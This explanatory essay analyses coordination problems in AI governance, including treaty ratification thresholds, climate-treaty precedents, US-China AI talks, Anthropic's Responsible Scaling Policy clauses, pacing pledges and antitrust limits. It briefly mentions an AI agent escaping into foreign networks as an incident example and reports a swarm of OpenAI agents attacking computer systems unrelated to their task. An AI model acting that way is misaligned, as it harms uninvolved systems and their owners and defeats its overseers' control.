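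The higher threshold doubles the total gain, from 30 to 60, but gives every government a veto. If each has an independent 95% chance of getting the treaty through its parliament, there is a 60% chance that all ten succeed, compared with a 91% chance that at least nine do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which must be ratified by all 44 states it lists, opened for signature in 1996 and has not entered into force.

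A ratification threshold may never be met, just as a law that starts only when the standards are ready may never start. A drafter could add a date on which the governments that have already ratified decide whether to go ahead without the others.

### What happened in the laboratory

Economists have tested these tools on volunteers playing for small sums. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) reports an experiment in which players voted on a minimum number of participants and then decided whether to join. The players' behaviour fitted a model in which some players dislike unequal outcomes, so they insist on a larger group than is efficient, or block a profitable one, to stop others from free-riding. Players who cared only about their own earnings should have chosen the most efficient threshold and met it.

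Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) found something similar in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*. Players in groups of four started with 20 tokens each. Every token given to a common fund paid each of the four players 0.4 tokens in some groups and 0.65 in others. Players could volunteer for an organisation that made its members contribute everything, and the volunteers could veto it after seeing how many had volunteered. At the lower rate, an organisation of three would leave each member with 24 tokens and the outsider, who contributed nothing, with 44. Most of the organisations that formed included all four players. A five-member treaty in the earlier example might therefore fail even though every member would gain from it.

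With a fixed threshold, the drafter also has to guess the right number. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) studied an alternative, the *binary conditional contribution mechanism*, in the *Journal of Public Economics*. Each player completes the sentence "I will contribute if at least *k* of us contribute in total", and the mechanism picks the largest group whose conditions are all met. Suppose five governments answer 2, 3, 3, 5 and "never". The first three are bound, because a group of three meets each of their conditions. If the last government changes its answer to 5, all five are bound.

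In theory, if players revise their answers over many rounds without exposing themselves to exploitation, they should reach an efficient outcome. In the experiments, the mechanism produced more contributions than ordinary voluntary giving. But a computer enforced the result, and players could learn from failed rounds without losing much. The mechanism also treats every contributor as equal, whereas a promise by the United States to restrain AI matters far more than one by Iceland. Governments could name specific countries in their conditions, but that would make it more complicated to find a group that satisfies everyone.

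The most worrying result for AI comes from *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012). Each player in a group of ten received €20 to keep, ten chips worth €0.10 and ten worth €1. Each chip given to the group paid every player €0.05. If the group gave fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, every player lost €15. Players could announce what they planned to give, but the announcements were not binding.

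When the danger point was fixed at 150 chips, nearly all groups avoided the loss. Each player's fair share was 15 chips, which cost €6, and a player who kept back the last €1 chip would save €0.95 but lose €15. Making the size of the loss uncertain, between €10 and €20, did little harm to cooperation. But cooperation collapsed when the danger point could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

Within that range, each extra €1 chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That was worth €0.15 to the giver, who also got the €0.05 payment, for a total return of €0.20. The ten players together gained €2 from each chip, so the group should have given everything, but each player did better by keeping the chip. Uncertainty had turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. On these figures, a player gains by giving a chip only if the range of possible danger points is narrower than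 16 chips, or about 5% either side of 150. Barrett and Dannenberg's follow-up experiment in 2014 found such a dividing line. Groups often succeeded when the range was narrower and almost always failed when it was wider.

Students with equal wealth and equal losses are a poor model of governments. Still, nobody knows within 5% how capable an AI system has to be before it could cause a catastrophe. Better tests might narrow the uncertainty, but probably not to 5%. Governments could instead set a limit themselves, with a known penalty for exceeding it. For example, a country whose companies trained a model above an agreed size without inspection could lose access to advanced chips.

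### Kyoto's double threshold

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions. It could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The second condition prevented the treaty from taking effect without most of the large polluters.

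Iceland's ratification met the first condition in May 2002. The second took another two and a half years. The United States, with 36.1% of the relevant emissions, had rejected the treaty in 2001. The other countries could still reach 55%, but only if Russia, which had 17.4%, ratified. This gave Russia a veto that the drafters had not written into the treaty. Russia ratified in November 2004, after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. The protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

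| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 11 ratifications, covering two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 countries, covering 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 CO<sub>2</sub> | December 1997 | February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 countries, covering 55% of world emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 |

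The Paris Agreement had a similar threshold and met it in under ten months, but each country sets its own target under Paris, so ratifying it commits a government to much less. The Montreal Protocol required real cuts, but it also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Unlike a threshold alone, these restrictions made staying out less attractive as more countries joined, which made the game more like an assurance game.

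An AI treaty could copy the Kyoto Protocol's rule for entering into force, but count shares of computing power instead of emissions. The United States probably hosts more than half of the world's AI computing power, so a 55% threshold would give it a veto from the start.

### The EU's offer of 30%

In March 2007 EU leaders promised to cut emissions by 20% from 1990 levels by 2020, whatever other countries did. They offered to make the cut 30% if other developed countries committed to "comparable" reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU never adopted the 30% target.

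Other countries' offers at the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 were too weak to trigger the EU's conditional offer to cut emissions by an extra ten percentage points. The United States proposed a cut of about 17% from 2005, which was only 3% or 4% below its 1990 level, and the bill to deliver it died in the Senate in 2010. The EU's extra cut came to roughly 560 million tonnes a year, or about 1% of world emissions, which was a small incentive for other countries to transform their energy supply. Australia, New Zealand and Norway had made conditional offers too, so several governments were waiting for one another.

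The condition was also vague. EU leaders had not said how to compare one country's cuts with another's, and deepening the EU's own cuts required agreement among governments that disagreed about the cost. In 2010 the Commission found that the conditions had not been met. By then the recession had lowered the estimated cost of the 20% target from €70 billion a year to €48 billion, and some governments wanted to go further anyway. Poland blocked conclusions pointing towards deeper cuts in 2011 and 2012. In 2020, emissions in the 27 countries now in the EU were about 31% below 1990 levels, partly because of the pandemic.

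Only the unconditional 20% worked, because it did not depend on anyone else. A drafter who adds a conditional part should write a condition that an official could check. For instance, the EU could promise to require outside audits of all advanced models if the United States and the UK do so by a stated date. It could also name the body that decides within 60 days whether they have. The offer should expire on a known date, so that other governments can't keep waiting for a better one.

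### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature on 5 September 2024. The treaty needs only five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. Once it has them, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait.

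The entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the four remaining ratifications must come from members. If all four arrived by 15 December 2026, the convention would start by 1 April 2027.

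No large country can delay this treaty as Russia delayed Kyoto. Andorra, Iceland, Moldova and Norway have all signed, and their ratifications would be enough to bring it into force. Even with this low threshold, the treaty has not taken effect quickly, perhaps because governments want to settle their own AI laws first or have more urgent legislation to pass. The low threshold also means the treaty could take effect without the United States, which has signed but not ratified, or China, which has not signed.

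Once the convention is in force, it binds only the parties that have ratified it. Each must take measures to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy, give an independent body the power to oversee this, and report on its progress within two years. The parties also gain a permanent conference, which must agree its own rules by consensus within 12 months. According to EU Monitor, the EU will seek 27 votes in the conference, one for each of its member states. If there were only the minimum of five parties and the other four had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes.

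Entry into force also opens the treaty to more countries. Only then can a country that is outside the Council of Europe and did not help draft the text join, by invitation and with every party's consent. Early ratification by a few small countries could therefore allow larger ones to join.

The convention's duties are hard to enforce. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they choose, and any party can leave with a few months' notice. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and governments may exempt activities that protect national security. Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them directly.

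The EU has declared that it will implement the convention through the AI Act, so delays to the Act also delay the convention's effect in the EU. Even if the convention takes effect in the spring of 2027, a company that sells CV-screening software will not have to meet the Act's high-risk duties until December of that year.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the strongest AI companies, have moved faster than the treaty by agreeing to much less. They also started with little agreed. After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, neither government mentioned competition over technology in its summary of the visit, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

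During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

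Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he instead announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

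Bessent's description leaves the agreement's scope unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers once to "any military decisions" and once to "major military actions". An autonomous drone that picks its own target might violate the first version but not the second. The agreement still goes beyond President Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

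These steps fall between the two games. Each government gains from hearing early that the other's AI agent has escaped into foreign networks, and loses little by listening. But reporting its own accident would reveal a weakness, so each has a reason to stay quiet and hope the other reports. The governments could reduce that temptation by listing the events that require an alert in the channel's rules and promising there not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, two months after the announcement, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

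The military promise is closer to a prisoner's dilemma. A weapon that doesn't wait for a person can react faster, and an outsider can hardly tell whether a person approved a strike. Cheating could go undetected for years, and the threat of retaliation deters least when detection is that slow.

Cooperation has not eased the competition over chips either. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reports that Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and that they still have to settle tariff cuts.

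### At home first, or abroad first?

A government that wants to slow the development of advanced AI can seek an international deal before restraining its own companies, or restrain them first and hope that others follow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made a case for each.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2030 to 2040. International coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, an order that allows a longer delay. The group estimates that a deal could delay superintelligence by years and possibly decades because it would cover every leading developer, whereas the United States acting alone could delay it by about a year at most.

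A deal is also slower to arrange. At least two governments have to agree on who inspects data centres, and inspections have to catch a state that is trying to cheat, which may require new hardware. If the deal collapses, chips that companies were barred from using for development could be used for a sudden sprint. Plan A tries to deter this by ensuring that each side could destroy the other's computing power.

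After AI company employees publicly called for an international effort, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) considered starting with measures in the US. The US government could act without anyone else's consent, although some measures may need Congress. For example, it could require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving little for building stronger models. It could also bar companies from automating AI research with models less than nine months old.

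The obvious objection is that this would help China. Bessent argues that American companies' lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, so they have to keep it. The AI Futures Project puts that lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. These figures imply that China would progress at roughly half its present speed without American work to copy. The group also says that American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a state. Racing ahead with poor security could therefore give China the strongest models soon after they are built.

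These estimates come from people who favour slowing down, and nobody can test them without actually slowing down. If China needs only four months to catch up, a year-long pause would erase the United States' lead. Slowing down without stopping would use up the lead more gradually.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a chance *r* that China would prefer to match its restraint, as in the assurance game, and that otherwise China would exploit it. Using the payoffs in the tables, if China will not move first, waiting is worth 1 and going first is worth 3*r*, so going first is better when *r* is above one third. Now suppose the United States can reverse course if China does not follow, which would leave it 0.2 worse off than if it had waited. Going first is then worth 3*r* + 0.8(1 − *r*), which is better than waiting when *r* is above about 9%.

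Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether restraint can be reversed. The AI Futures Project thinks it can, since the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. That requires American officials to measure China's progress accurately, including unreleased Chinese models, and to act within months. Governments seldom act that quickly, and a company that has reassigned its researchers may not be able to either. But if the United States seeks a deal before regulating its own companies, the deal may never come, and the country would have no experience of regulating them.

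Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, takes a position between the two. He wants companies to admit outside evaluators first. Democratic governments and industry would then govern the pace of development, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He rejects a full pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Export controls protect the lead that makes it less risky for the United States to restrain its own AI development, but they may also make China less willing to agree to limits on AI while the United States restricts its access to chips.

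One rule can combine the two routes. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project suggests a limit on the risk that companies may create, set at first to a level the United States could reach by acting alone. The US government would tighten the limit if China adopted similar regulation and relax it if China accelerated. This matching pledge has the weakness of the EU's 30% offer unless the law defines what counts as similar regulation. The law also needs to restrict how far the limit can be relaxed, or the government could abandon it over a rumour of Chinese progress.

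## Writing company commitments that depend on competitors

AI companies can make matching pledges too, but they have even less information than governments because they can't see each other's unreleased models. The fullest example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose commitments hardly depended on anyone else when it began in 2023.

Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. Anthropic's first version set out a series of capability levels and the safeguards each one needed. The company committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this pledge in a critical review, *Anthropic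 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The original 2023 promise had an exception that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer reached or was about to reach one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

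Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company still promises unconditionally to keep its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But it now only recommends that the industry protect the most capable models from theft by state-backed hackers.

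### Appendix A, clause by clause

What remains of the link to competitors is in Appendix A, which contains three competitor-contingent commitments. This is the wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July:

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence needed | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and no competitor will soon have one | "Clear evidence" about competitors | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay until it can or until its lead is gone |
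| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument | "Strong evidence" about all of them | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | "Strong evidence" about that safeguard | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

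The first two clauses apply only to models that can largely automate AI research. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times their cost. It also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test is not met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow. The first two clauses could therefore remain inactive while AI does much of the research, as long as it can't yet replace the whole staff.

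Under the first clause, if Anthropic is four months ahead, it can delay for at most about four months, because the duty ends when it loses the lead. The policy doesn't specify how many months make a lead "significant", so a company two months ahead could argue either way.

The third clause is the easiest to trigger, but it doesn't require Anthropic to copy a safeguard that would cost it much more than it cost the competitor. This leaves out the hardest cases, because competition mainly discourages safeguards that are expensive or slow.

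Anthropic decides for itself whether a trigger has occurred, using its "best judgment", according to the appendix. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy and decides with the chief executive whether to go ahead with a model. Outsiders have a small role. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who can appoint some of the directors, asks for one, or if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. About once a year it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review doesn't assess whether its decisions were right.

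### Three developers, one of them silent

Suppose Anthropic and a competitor, B, both have highly capable models. B publishes its tests, can show that it has contained the risk, and has one cheap safeguard that Anthropic lacks. A third developer, C, discloses little. Which clauses bind Anthropic depends on what it can find out about C:

| What Anthropic knows about C | In the lead | Strong competitors | Upleveling |
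|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing reliable | No | No | Yes |
| C is level and careless | No | No | Yes |
| C is level and careful | No | Yes, it must match B and C | Yes |
| C is years behind | No, because B is level | Yes, it must match B | Yes |

Whether C stays silent or is proven careless, Anthropic only has to try to copy B's cheap safeguard, and neither clause that could delay a model applies.

If all three companies had adopted Appendix A, only C would have a duty to match the others, because C can see that both its competitors are careful, while Anthropic and B can't see whether C is. But nobody outside C could check that it was keeping its promise.

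The word "all" makes the second clause harder to trigger as the number of competitors grows. Suppose every competitor is careful and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one. The clause would then apply 64% of the time with two competitors, but only 33% of the time with five.

A drafter could specify in advance how to treat a competitor that doesn't disclose its safeguards. For example, if a competitor refuses an outside evaluation for 90 days, the company could stop counting that competitor and match the safeguards of the others. This would be risky if that competitor were ahead and the safeguard took months to build, so the drafter could limit the rule to safeguards that take little time, such as monitoring how employees use the company's own models.

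### Tightening and loosening

Appendix A tightens Anthropic's safeguards when competitors are careful. The exception in its earlier versions loosened them when competitors were careless. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote conditions on competitors into their 2025 frameworks too:

| Framework | Effect of competitors | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | May loosen if another developer reaches a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Must acknowledge the overall risk and argue for regulation |
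| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | No stated test |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May loosen if it confirms that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Must announce the change, judge that it adds little risk, and stay more protective than the other developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 onwards | Tightens if competitors are careful or Anthropic is clearly ahead | The three clauses of Appendix A |

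The two directions lead to different results when nobody knows what a competitor is doing. Under its 2024 wording, Anthropic needed to learn that C was careless before it lowered its safeguards, whereas now it has to raise them only if it learns that C is careful. If the competitor discloses nothing, the company stays at its starting level of protection, which Williams and Freund describe as lower after the change.

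OpenAI's version has two conditions worth copying. OpenAI must confirm the other company's conduct before it loosens any of its own requirements, and it must stay safer than that company. But the second condition weakens whenever the least careful developer lowers its standards, so a drafter might add a fixed minimum.

Anthropic can still take careless competitors into account. It may go ahead with a model when risk across the industry is high by arguing that the model adds little to that risk. It must then compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and describe what it has done to promote regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. This check is stronger than any in Appendix A, and it applies to the decision most likely to need a check.

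### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic's main defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument against pausing depends on how likely a pause is to lose the company its lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, imagines that things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic gets to the most powerful AI first, and 60% of the time if a competitor does. If a pause would raise Anthropic's 80% to 85% but had probability *p* of losing it the lead, the chance of things going well would be 85% × (1 − *p*) + 60% × *p*, which is above 80% only if *p* is below 20%. So the argument is strong against a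 pause of a year and much weaker against one of a few weeks. It also depends on the 80% and 60% estimates, and most companies probably think the world would be safer with them in the lead.

A second defence of the new policy is that it is more honest. Williams and Freund note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. They were unhappy with the new policy at first but came to prefer it on balance, because they think a company should be open about its constraints instead of leaving promises in place that it won't keep.

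Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance, but still considers the change a broken promise. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like a sailor tied to a mast. One of them, Evan Hubinger, had publicly scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Hubinger later said he had only meant that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that they would never move. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its word.

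The argument that the promise was always conditional, because it had an exception for careless competitors, is only partly convincing. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it pauses while others race ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", so it replaced the promise without first having to use the exception. Williams and Freund also think Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

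Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues instead in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits, because a strong presumption against changes makes companies afraid to admit mistakes. That is reasonable for technical details such as how often to test a model, but less so for a commitment meant to hold even when keeping it hurts the company. If the company can rewrite such a commitment whenever it seems unwise, others learn only what the company currently intends.

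Karnofsky largely agrees that the new clauses are vague. He sees them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and doesn't expect them to solve the coordination problem. He argues that a stricter clause could force Anthropic into a costly delay that nobody thought wise, because the company knows so little about its competitors' safeguards and internal models. But this lack of knowledge is a reason to get better information as well as to promise less.

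Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" is easier to address, because the remedies they suggest don't depend on competitors. Anthropic could commit to a minimum number of staff or amount of spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. They also worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken those frameworks without copying its new public risk reports.

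### Trying to end the wait

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, according to a headline collected by The AI Daily Brief.

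The statement gave each company some evidence that people at its competitors shared its worries, which helps in an assurance game. But the signatories don't set their employers' training schedules. Legislators in New York have also called for a jointly negotiated framework for pacing.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for doing so. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, common safety standards and limits on pace agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments.

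Anthropic committed to the first step alone because it needed nobody else's agreement, and by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, a commentator's newsletter (Parekh, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei on the day the essay came out. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had argued against a slowdown, which would make demand for his company's chips less urgent. The three heads who agreed with Amodei had agreed to an idea, which is much easier than changing a training schedule.

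### Six weeks and 14 days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens already moved, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

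Amodei also proposed that the law make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before they use a significantly stronger model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try this for 14 days.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project and two other researchers have estimated how much these measures would delay various milestones:

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
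| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). The others are medians from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. All of the figures rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so they aren't independent of each other. The estimates for the waiting periods also assume that developers keep observing those periods as AI progress speeds up, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

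The training delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's other research continues, so its staff can start the January run with better methods. The waiting periods also slow progress by less than their length suggests, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate. Even with the six more generations of models he assumes, 14 days for each would total only 84 days.

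Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if Lifland's estimate is roughly right, a company can spend six weeks improving its security and delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days. The delay would then do little to slow AI down, but the argument that a company can't pause briefly on its own without falling too far behind would also be weaker. Investors don't seem to have been alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day, though a single day's share price is poor evidence of the long-term cost.

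Amodei attributed the delay to Anthropic's own standard of alignment and security, which triggers none of the three clauses in Appendix A. The delay, the most visible restraint since the rewrite, was therefore at management's discretion. Since April 2026 the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause in other cases, though it was already free to do so (Anthropic 2026, version history).

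Mowshowitz promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. Six weeks probably doesn't meet that test, but a much longer delay might. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the six weeks were a pause at all, since the company might just have finished one training run and not been ready for the next. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

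Competitors don't seem to have answered with matching delays. According to a comment on the same post, OpenAI had also slowed down in the autumn, but because of its own safety problems. Amodei expects good practices to spread through recruitment instead. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that a leading company also pulls its competitors into a faster race. Recruitment is also more likely to spread practices that appeal to engineers than practices that slow their work.

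### What embedded evaluators can check

Embedded evaluators could supply the evidence that Appendix A lacks. C may refuse to show Anthropic its test results, but it might show them to an evaluator who tells the other companies only whether C can make a strong argument for safety. If C can, Anthropic has to match C and B. An evaluator with access to training records could also settle whether Anthropic's delay was real.

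As with the White House Accord's audits, the results are comparable only if the evaluators at different companies use the same test. The evaluators must also be independent. Anthropic already bars its outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff, and a drafter could apply the same rule to evaluators.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisors away, a company that has voluntarily invited an evaluator can presumably withdraw the invitation. In his November essay, Amodei therefore says he wants the law to require embedded evaluators, among other things. Lifland supports this requirement but thinks the essay as a whole doesn't go far enough.

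### When competitors may agree to slow down

Amodei concedes that some of the coordination in his second step is "legally challenging". US and EU competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, and an agreement to release better models more slowly could look like one.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The court held that the society couldn't justify the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

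Even a public offer to a competitor can lead to antitrust action. In 2004 Valassis, a US publisher of newspaper coupons, told investors on a conference call that it would stop cutting prices if its only major competitor did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. "We will delay our next model if you delay yours" has the same structure, although its purpose is very different and a regulator might well decide not to act.

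The EU has been more flexible in at least one case. In 1999 the European Commission allowed washing-machine makers to agree to stop making their least efficient models, because the savings for buyers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. AI companies would have to show a similar benefit, which is harder when the harm they are preventing hasn't happened yet.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do:

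- A company that slows down alone, without making its decision conditional on anyone else's, has agreed to nothing.
- Companies can generally lobby together for a law that slows all of them.
- Shared safety tests are usually acceptable if they don't serve as a cover for limiting competition.
- An agreement on when to train or release models carries the most risk, unless a government requires it or grants legal protection.

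Governments have granted such protection before. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate and to give them a defence against antitrust claims. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

### Drafting a better pledge

Anthropic could promise to keep its 14-day wait whatever happens, and to extend it to 60 days once OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have adopted a 60-day wait. An outside evaluator would have 30 days to confirm that they had. If any of the three refused to let the evaluator in, Anthropic would stay at 14 days and publicly name that company.

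This version names the competitors and gives the decision to someone outside Anthropic. It also states the consequence of silence and prevents a careless competitor from pushing the wait below 14 days. Because this commitment is a conditional offer about the pace of development, Anthropic should ask the Justice Department about it before publishing it. On Gould and Bostock's estimates, lengthening the wait from 14 days to 60 would delay superintelligence by another 89 days.
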